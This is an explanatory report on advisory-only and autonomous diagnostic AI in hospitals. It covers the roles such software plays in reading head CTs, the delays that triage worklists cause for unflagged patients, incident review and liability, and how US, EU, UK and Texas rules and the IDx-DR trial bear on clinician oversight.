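# Advisory-only diagnostic AI in hospitals: the rules, the review of incidents, and liability

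## What is advisory-only diagnostic AI, and who reviews it when care goes wrong?

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a patient's scans, test results or notes and produces a finding about what may be wrong. In advisory-only use, the AI gives a finding or recommendation, and a clinician makes and signs the decision. In autonomous use, the AI's result takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. Many regulators and hospitals allow only advisory use. This rule requires a clinician to make the decision, but it doesn't determine how much the software influences that decision or who examines the software's role when a patient is harmed.

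### Image readers, risk scores and language models

Image readers are AI tools that mark, measure or classify what they detect in X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. They make up most of the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, listed 1,039 radiology tools among its AI devices in December 2025, nearly 80% of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

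A risk score turns many measurements into one number. A familiar example is the sepsis alert, which recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as new vital signs and blood results arrive. The software notifies a nurse or doctor when the risk passes a set threshold. Emergency departments can also score patients on arrival. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* describes e-triage, which estimates how likely a patient is to need critical care, an emergency procedure or a hospital bed, and combines these probabilities into a level from 1 to 5.

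Some language-model assistants draft text from what a clinician has already written. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a clinician then revises and finalises. Other assistants work from the scan itself, such as Aidoc's First Read, which drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to approve. Hall (2026) reported that the FDA had given First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the review of a device but does not authorise its sale. Whether an assistant works from text or images matters in law because software that analyses images directly remains a medical device in the United States.

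When they advise, all three kinds are forms of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient.

### One head CT, five roles

Suppose a man of 70 falls at home, hits his head and has a CT scan in the emergency department. The doctors want to know whether he has an intracranial haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull. Software that detects these bleeds could be used at five points in his care.

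The software could run before anyone opens the scan and reorder the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. If it detects a suspected bleed, the man's scan moves to the front. FDA's *Product Classification* defines such products as triage and notification software, which prioritises urgent images and gives the user no other information from its analysis. The radiologist still reads every scan, but reads the flagged ones sooner. In acute stroke, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a tool associated with a 23-minute reduction in the time from a patient's arrival to the arterial puncture that begins treatment.

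The software could instead check the scan after the radiologist has finished. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, researchers ran it on head CTs that radiologists had already reported as clear, and a neuroradiologist reviewed every scan on which the AI disagreed. Such checks can catch missed bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 emergency examinations, of which 176 showed a bleed. Together, the three products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other eight. The researchers did not adjudicate the scans that both radiologists and all three products had called clear, so these counts exclude any bleed that they all missed.

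The radiologist could instead see the AI's mark during the reading. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, distinguishes this concurrent reading from second reading, in which the radiologist completes an unaided interpretation before seeing the output. A concurrent mark can draw the radiologist's attention before they have formed a view. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it misses something and marks nothing. Wrong marks also slow the reading. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers one study in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds on scans with a false alarm.

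The software could instead clear normal scans, in which case no radiologist would open the man's scan if the AI rated it normal. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) analyse this "rule-out" arrangement mathematically in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. A scan counts as positive only if both the AI and the radiologist call it positive. This reduces false alarms but adds a miss for every diseased patient whom the AI clears and the radiologist would have caught. The harm is smallest when the AI's misses are patients whom the radiologist would have missed anyway. They prove that the combination performs better as the AI's and radiologist's scores correlate more closely on diseased patients, and worse as they correlate more closely on healthy ones. In September 2026 Vara, a maker of breast-screening software, announced European certification for a product that reports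 normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

Last, the software could issue the report on its own, whatever it finds. The FDA has authorised no device that interprets radiology images without a doctor, according to *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, an undated handout from the American College of Radiology. Quality also varies between models. In February 2026 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported one radiologist's comparison of four generative models on chest X-rays. Acceptability ranged from 28% to 67%, and the rate of hallucination (invented content) ranged from 5% to 55%.

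Diagnostic AI is advisory when it reorders the worklist, shows a mark during the reading or checks the scan afterwards, because a radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report. It is autonomous when it clears normal scans or issues the report alone. Clearing is an autonomous role because the AI's result is the diagnosis for any patient whose scan it clears. The American College of Radiology and RSNA made the same distinction when they asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

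Some arrangements are close to that line. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes "first-reader" use, in which the AI reads the images first and the radiologist reviews the candidates it picked out. The radiologist signs the result but may have given little attention to the rest of the image. Terms also vary. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* separates "assistive" software, which only annotates or alerts, from "advisory" software, which makes a recommendation for the clinician to approve or reject. Both leave the decision to the clinician and count as advisory-only use.

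### How an advisory tool can delay a patient

The word "advisory" describes who decides. It is no measure of influence, as the worklist tool shows.

Two figures describe how often such a tool errs. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive in a patient who has the condition, and specificity is the probability that it is negative in a patient who does not. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives an average sensitivity of 93.6% and an average specificity of 93.4% for 12 FDA-cleared triage tools that detect bleeds.

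Suppose 1,000 head CTs arrive and 100 show a bleed. At those averages, the software flags 94 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 59 of the 900 clear scans. The other six bleeds have lower priority than all 153 flagged scans. The delay depends on the queue. Assume one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, spends 30 minutes on an average scan and finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. In the standard queueing model that the FDA researchers use, patients wait two hours on average without AI. With AI, flagged scans take up about 12.2% of the radiologist's time. The average wait for an unflagged scan is then two hours divided by 1 − 0.122, or about 2 hours 17 minutes, while a flagged scan waits about 27 minutes.

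A patient whose bleed the software misses waits 17 minutes longer than if the hospital had never installed it, and 110 minutes longer than a patient whose bleed it catches. Nobody accepts or rejects any advice about the missed patient. People with bleeds still benefit as a group, since 94 of them each wait about an hour and a half less.

People with urgent conditions that no software targets can end up waiting longer. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue with one tool for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural bleeds, which lie beneath the brain's outer membrane. Waits grew significantly for patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a different type of bleed that neither tool targeted. The simulation assumed a single radiologist, so it estimates the largest likely effect. The researchers had validated an earlier single-tool version against real cases, but they had no clinical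 data to confirm the version with several tools.

Hospital data support the point that reordering a worklist changes when scans are read without anyone weighing the AI's opinion. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* covers one study in which the radiologists did not know that software was rearranging their list. The median time to report a non-urgent scan that the AI had flagged still fell from 512 minutes to 19. A maximum waiting time, which *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes, is a partial remedy for the scans left behind. Once a scan has waited that long, it moves to the front whatever the AI's result.

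Clinicians can also read too much into the absence of a flag. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, covered triage tools for blocked brain arteries. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know the tools' intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which a developer markets a device. The FDA reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage. The mistake is easy to make because most unflagged scans are clear. In the example above, 841 of 847 are (99.3%), partly because bleeds are uncommon, but the tool missed bleeds in the other six patients. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concluded that clinicians should not use a negative AI result alone to rule out a significant finding.

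### Who looks at the case afterwards

Suppose the man's bleed is one of the six, and he loses consciousness before a radiologist opens his scan. This is a clinical incident, an event in care that harmed a patient or could have. If a nurse had noticed his drowsiness and got the scan read in time, it would have been a near miss, an incident that someone caught before it harmed the patient.

The review begins when someone reports the incident, often a nurse, doctor or radiographer on the shift. That person may not know that AI played a part, because a scan the AI didn't flag looks like any other scan in the queue. In the United States, the FDA advises staff at facilities that must report device problems to follow their own facility's procedure. Reporting to outside bodies happens alongside the hospital's own review.

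An investigation team then works out how the incident happened and how to prevent another. The team usually includes patient-safety staff and clinicians who had no part in the case. For the man with the bleed, the team would need the time his scan arrived, the software's output, the order of the queue and the time a radiologist opened the scan.

Clinicians doing peer review judge a narrower question, whether the radiologist read the scan as a competent colleague would have. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes this kind of review at a British teleradiology company, where 30 radiologists audited their colleagues' reports. They looked at each original scan before seeing the report and the AI's image, and none audited their own reports. Reviewers may also grade the disagreements they find. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* compared trainees' provisional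 reports on 1,250 CT scans with consultants' final reports and found that they differed in 14% of cases. On the RADPEER grading scale, 3% of cases involved a clinically significant finding that the first reader should have identified. Peer review works well for a misread scan but poorly for the man's case, because the radiologist may have read his scan perfectly, though two hours late.

The board's quality committee uses the findings of investigations across many cases to judge whether care is safe and whether the hospital has made the changes it promised. Five delayed scans in a year, all unflagged, would concern the committee much more than a single one.

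The audit committee checks whether the hospital's controls work. A control is any arrangement meant to prevent or detect a failure. The *NHS Audit Committee Handbook* (2024), published by HFMA, the association of finance staff in British health care, gives members responsibility for scrutinising risks and controls in every part of an NHS organisation, not only its accounts. The Scottish Government's *Blueprint for Good Governance* likewise describes audit arrangements as a way to assure the board that internal controls function as intended. An audit committee does not normally reopen the clinical case to decide whether the scan showed a bleed or whether the radiologist was at fault. It relies heavily on other people's reviews. At North Tees and Hartlepool NHS Foundation Trust, for instance, the committee's terms require it to review the findings of other assurance functions, inside and outside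 the organisation, and to consider what they imply for governance. In the man's case, it might ask whether the worklist had a maximum waiting time and who checked that this limit worked. Some hospitals give this task to the quality committee when the controls are clinical.

Insurers and courts, not these bodies, decide who pays for the harm. The claims they consider are mainly for negligence or product liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. Clinicians are judged against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. The radiologist in the man's case never had a chance to override the software (reject its finding or recommendation), so a claim might depend on how the hospital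 set up its queue or how the developer designed and described the tool.

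## Which laws keep the clinician as the decision-maker?

Few laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom require a clinician to make the diagnosis. Most affect who decides only indirectly, and they differ in what happens when a hospital lets an AI result stand without review. Some rules require a human decision, so the hospital or clinician would be breaking the law. Others encourage one by regulating software more lightly when a clinician stays in control. In a third group, the drafters assumed that a person would decide and gave that person powers or duties, but nobody breaks the rule if no such person exists.

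American device law mainly rewards human control, through an exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check.

### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

The legal definition of a medical device is wide enough to include software for diagnosing disease. In December 2016 Congress took some software out of that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exemption for clinical decision support is now in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance of 29 January that superseded a version of 6 January, explains how the agency applies it. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

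1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
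4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software that meets all four is not a device, and its developer can sell it without FDA review. The software must give its recommendations to a healthcare professional. If it gives them to patients or their carers, it is a device.

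The exemption depends on how the developer intends the software to be used, as shown by its design and labelling. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it is misusing the software, but that alone does not turn an exempt product into a device. A developer can instead apply for authorisation to sell autonomous software, which the FDA has granted to a few tools outside radiology.

### Why an image reader is a device however advisory it is

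Software that looks for a bleed on a head CT cannot qualify for the exemption, because it analyses a medical image. This is true even if the software only offers options. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that gives a clinician a prioritised list of possible diagnoses for an abnormality, based on its size, shape or appearance in an image, though the exemption favours such lists in text-based tools.

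The FDA reads "image" broadly, to include photographs of skin, digital pathology slides, and even pictures taken for a non-medical purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. It also reads "pattern" broadly, as repeated measurements of a signal. Continuous glucose readings are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result is ordinary medical information. Cases in between are less obvious. The FDA lets an exempt tool use a lung patient's average daily step count, but treats five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern.

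The requirement that a radiologist be in charge usually comes from the type of device the FDA has authorised, not from device status alone. For example, federal regulations describe software that marks suspicious areas on scans as not meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review (21 CFR 892.2070). A developer would need a different authorisation to sell such software as a replacement.

That restriction applies to the seller. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also provides that it does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. A hospital that stopped having radiologists check the software's marks would therefore face state law and negligence claims before it faced FDA action.

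### A text-based tool whose reasons a clinician can check

Suppose a tool reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report of her latest mammogram but not the image itself, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The report counts as medical information, the list counts as a recommendation, and the doctor has time to think. The exemption then depends on whether the doctor can check the basis for the recommendation.

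The FDA describes a version that fails. Its labelling states the purpose, the intended users and patients, and the size of the training data (100,000 cases from ten clinical sites), but does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record or the report. The doctor cannot tell whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. The output also does not identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation for this woman. Without these facts the doctor can only trust the list or ignore it, so the software is a device.

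For the tool to pass, its developer would have to supply the missing information. The guidance recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In the FDA's example of a passing tool, which suggests treatments for kidney failure, the output includes the names of the guidelines used and shows how the patient's details match their criteria.

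The FDA applies this standard regardless of how complex the software is or whether its method is proprietary. It asks for information whose meaning the doctor can understand and whose sources they can identify. It does not ask for a complete explanation of a model's internal workings, which nobody could give for a large language model. A language model that cites a guideline and quotes the relevant part of the record could plausibly meet the standard, though a fluent justification does not prove that the model reached its answer that way. Developers can use other methods to meet the criterion, and the FDA notes that some may have to test with users whether their explanations work.

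### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease, because the agency considered such an output to direct the clinician instead of supporting them. The 2026 guidance keeps that reading of the law, but the FDA will exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all four criteria. This means that the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements in those cases.

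Software can now recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It can predict the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It can also offer a single diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are very unlikely. In several of these examples, the FDA specifies that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output.

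The change removes an incentive for developers to avoid regulation by adding implausible alternatives to the right answer and calling the result a list. But a doctor can accept a single recommendation without comparing it with anything, whereas a list at least requires a choice. The FDA does not review these products before sale, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether only one option is appropriate. The products are still legally devices, and the agency could start enforcing the requirements again.

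The FDA does not extend this leniency to urgent decisions. It does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also cites automation bias, which it considers worse when there is little time to weigh other information. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third criterion, as a question of what counts as a recommendation. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion matters because the leniency covers only software that meets the remaining criteria. Software that makes an urgent recommendation therefore stays regulated, even when that recommendation is the only sensible option.

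Software can be a device even if it analyses no images. Suppose a radiologist has reported the bleed in the 70-year-old man with the head injury, and a text-based tool uses the report to advise the emergency doctor to transfer him to a neurosurgical centre. The FDA's nearest example is software that uses a radiologist's findings and other admission details to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. That software is a device, and the tool in the man's case very probably would be too. Sepsis alerts are also devices, even when they work only from the medical record.

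| Software in the FDA's examples | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses for an abnormality in an image | Device | It analyses an image |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Not a device | It meets all four criteria |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing its inputs or key variables | Device | The clinician cannot check its reasons |
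| Predicts future cardiovascular events from routine clinical data | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the requirements | It gives one output, for a decision that is not urgent |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same data | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Detects sepsis from the medical record and sounds an alarm | Device | It gives a specific, urgent output |

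The FDA thereby accepts that a clinician's presence is no safeguard if the clinician has no time to think. This is a sensible standard, and stricter than only requiring a doctor to sign the result. But it only brings urgent software under the FDA's review, and doesn't give the doctor who receives the alarm any more time.

### The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The exemption depends partly on what kind of input the software analyzes. Generative AI is hard to classify this way because one product can accept almost any input, perform several tasks and answer similar questions differently. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, proposes another way of assessing risk. It changes no rules. The FDA stated that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the agency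 has the legal authority to adopt these ideas.

The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One describes how independently the function acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, sets out four steps:

- information that directs nobody to do anything, such as a cardiovascular risk score
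- information that directs an action, such as pressing someone to seek emergency care
- action by the software under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis describes how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both.

A function's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low in risk, while advice about whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke. By the same logic, a chatbot that told the man of 70 he could stay at home after his fall would rank high, even if it was called advisory, took no action and left the decision to him.

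The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Innolitics says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive, while Hall Render says only that such a disclaimer "may not" do so. The FDA would look at what the output leads a person to do and how a conversation is likely to develop, because an exchange that starts with general information can end in instructions.

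This matters for advisory-only use because a disclaimer is the easiest way to claim that a human decides. Under the FDA's approach, a product that tells a nurse to give a drug now would not lower its risk by adding that the clinician remains responsible. Actual supervision would lower it, because action under a clinician's supervision ranks below autonomous action. The framework would therefore favor human control, as the exemption does, but would depend more on how much control the human has. The FDA also asked how to treat measurements and similar outputs that users may be unable to check themselves.

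A function's position on the grid would affect how much evidence the developer needs. The agency suggests that developers run structured tests on the finished product and then, if necessary, confirm the results in realistic clinical use. They could do so by running the software on real cases while hiding its output from the people giving care, or by having clinicians judge its answers. One proposed test for systems that carry out several steps by themselves is whether they pause for human approval before an irreversible action.

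Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative products are devices at all. The discussion paper also leaves unclear how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device and how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring. The law firm notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, so formal policy on generative AI could also take years.

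Sources disagree about whether a regulated generative device already exists. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two may be using different definitions. Innolitics says UpDoc's conversation runs on top of a fixed protocol, so the language model does not make clinical decisions freely.

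### How industry, doctors and hospitals replied

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from the professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supported the two axes and agreed with the point about disclaimers. But it complained that the FDA had explained what fails to make an output less directive without explaining what would work. As a result, it said, companies could describe similar products differently and reviewers could disagree about them. The Chamber asked for objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

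The Chamber also wanted to limit how the grid could be used. It thought a product's position on the grid should guide risk management and evidence, but should not become a new classification system or automatically trigger a particular route to market. It feared that with sharp boundaries, small differences in description would lead to large differences in regulation, and developers would design products to avoid the stricter rules. This is a fair objection to any grid, and the existing exemption has the same weakness, since a tool that analyzes the radiologist's report can be exempt but one that measures the image cannot. The Chamber also argued that software for patients should not automatically count as riskier, and that the FDA should consider how an output leads to action, including whether a person reviews it first and what qualifications that person has.

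After the FDA held its first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, argued that the agency's existing powers before and after sale were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the FDA to update its routes to market.

The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, which fits the FDA's approach but does not settle any of the hard cases. The American Hospital Association submitted recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). Provider groups more generally pressed the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of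 generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

The providers have identified a real problem with relying on a human check. A hospital can see whether its doctors review the output, but usually not how the developer trained the model or what an update changed. However, who is responsible for evaluating a product is a separate question from who pays when a patient is harmed.

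### The European Union: device class and human oversight

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation places software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class is IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. A notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) must certify any such software in class IIa or above. The mammogram follow-up tool would therefore need outside certification in the EU even if its reasons were clear enough to exempt it in the United States.

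Rule 11 is based on the assumption that software supplies information and somebody else uses it to make decisions, but it does not require this. Vara's autonomous software for normal mammograms, for example, has European certification. Official guidance on Rule 11 from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of national regulators, modestly favours advisory use by suggesting a lower risk class for it. The guidance suggests class III for software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition, class IIb for software that drives its management, and class IIa for software that only informs its management. This gives a developer a reason to describe a bleed detector as informing the radiologist, regardless of how a busy department uses it in practice.

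The AI Act adds rules on human oversight. It counts an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Because of Rule 11, that covers most diagnostic AI. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

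- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These are all abilities, so Article 14 ensures that someone can reject a result but does not require anyone to review each one. The same article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their users generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such requirement for a diagnosis.

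Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to use the system according to the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor how the system operates, make sure any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents.

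Being able to override the triage software's output would have done little for the man whose bleed it missed. Oversight of a worklist has to cover the whole queue, so someone with the authority to change the settings would need to track how long unflagged scans wait and how often they show a bleed. Article 26 is better suited to this than a signature on each report, because it requires the hospital to monitor the system and give someone the authority to act.

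None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that scores patients on arrival may have to comply eight months before a bleed detector does.

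The rules could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Oversight duties would then apply to devices only through later measures under device law. The same proposal would put some software in a lower risk class than Rule 11 does now.

### When data protection law demands a person

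Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, is the closest European law comes to a general requirement that a human make the decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities give decisions about access to health services as an example of a significant effect. They also expect human involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must do more than routinely sign it off.

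The exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The decision may use health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable protection for the patient's rights. Software that sends a woman a normal mammogram result with no radiologist involved could therefore hold a valid device certificate and still need a separate justification under Article 22.

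Advisory tools usually fall outside Article 22 because a clinician makes the decision, but a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes that less certain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors almost always accept an AI finding might be making automated decisions, even if the doctors sign off on each one. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to medicine, because a doctor who examines the patient and reads the scan has far more independent information than a lender who mostly sees a number.

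Worklist software is even harder to classify under Article 22. It reorders the queue without human review, but it is debatable whether changing the order is a "decision" about a patient.

### The United Kingdom

British device law does not require a human to make the decision either. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, usually treats decision support software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. Software may fall outside the rules if it only provides information and the professional ultimately relies on their own knowledge. This resembles the American exemption, but the MHRA's guidance does not include a detailed list of required developer disclosures comparable to the FDA's.

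The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It loosened the rules on automated decisions in general but kept tight limits on significant decisions that use health data. It also describes a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which puts into statute what European authorities had said in guidance.

Radiation law is stricter in that the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of the outcome when a hospital exposes a patient to X-rays. The regulations give such tasks to trained people whom the employer has entitled to do them. On a natural reading, an AI result that nobody has looked at does not meet this requirement. The rule covers X-rays, mammograms and CT, but not ultrasound or MRI, which use no ionising radiation, so whether a hospital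 may let AI clear a scan can depend on the type of scan.

### Texas and the US medical boards

The FDA regulates medical products, but US states decide who may practise medicine. State licensing laws allow only licensed people to practise, and they generally count diagnosis as part of medical practice. These laws are the closest American law comes to a general requirement that a human make the diagnosis. However, legislatures wrote them to stop unlicensed people from practising, and it is unsettled how they apply to software that a hospital has lawfully installed.

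Texas has a more specific law, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. It allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law prohibits the use. They must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use the technology. Civil penalties range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for the worst deliberate violations.

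A practitioner who does not review the record breaks the law. But the law does not require the practitioner to form an opinion before seeing the AI's output, or to spend a minimum amount of time on the case. A practitioner who reads an AI draft, finds nothing obviously wrong and signs it has probably complied.

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors. Under its 2024 policy, doctors who use AI remain accountable for their decisions and for any resulting harm, and they should be able to explain why they followed or rejected the software's recommendation. The policy does not bind individual boards, though it may influence how they judge a complaint. It also assumes that the doctor had a chance to judge the recommendation. In a worklist delay like the man's, the radiologist had no such chance, and a rule about personal accountability barely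 addresses the people who chose the software and set up the queue.

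## Where may diagnostic AI act without a clinician's review?

Regulators have allowed diagnostic AI to act without a clinician's review for a few narrow tasks. The longest-running example is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine.

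### An eye test without an eye specialist

IDx-DR tests for diabetic retinopathy in the primary care office, because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. A staff member takes two photographs of each retina and sends them to the developer's server. According to Retinal Physician, the software returns either a finding of more than mild retinopathy, with a referral to an eye care professional, or a negative result, with a repeat test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The patient's doctor receives the result and explains it, but no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

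The evidence for the authorisation came from a trial that the developer, IDx, ran at ten primary care offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic photographs and a depth scan of the retina. Expert readers graded these without seeing the software's result, so the trial compared the software with people who had better images.

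The software and the readers both produced a usable result for 819 participants. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. The software flagged 173 of these and missed 25, who made up 4.3% of the 581 people with a negative result. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. IDx had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. After adjustment for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

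An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice photographers and partly to the stricter comparison. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about six of those 198 patients, but it missed 25.

The trial also shows why patients need follow-up when the software gives no result. The software rejected the photographs of 33 participants whose other images the experts could grade, and ten of the 33 had the disease. Under the warnings in the FDA's decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, a patient with no result should immediately get another test or a referral.

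The same decision limits the product to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It includes a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma. Eleven trial participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. Those results were correct for the condition the software tests for, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

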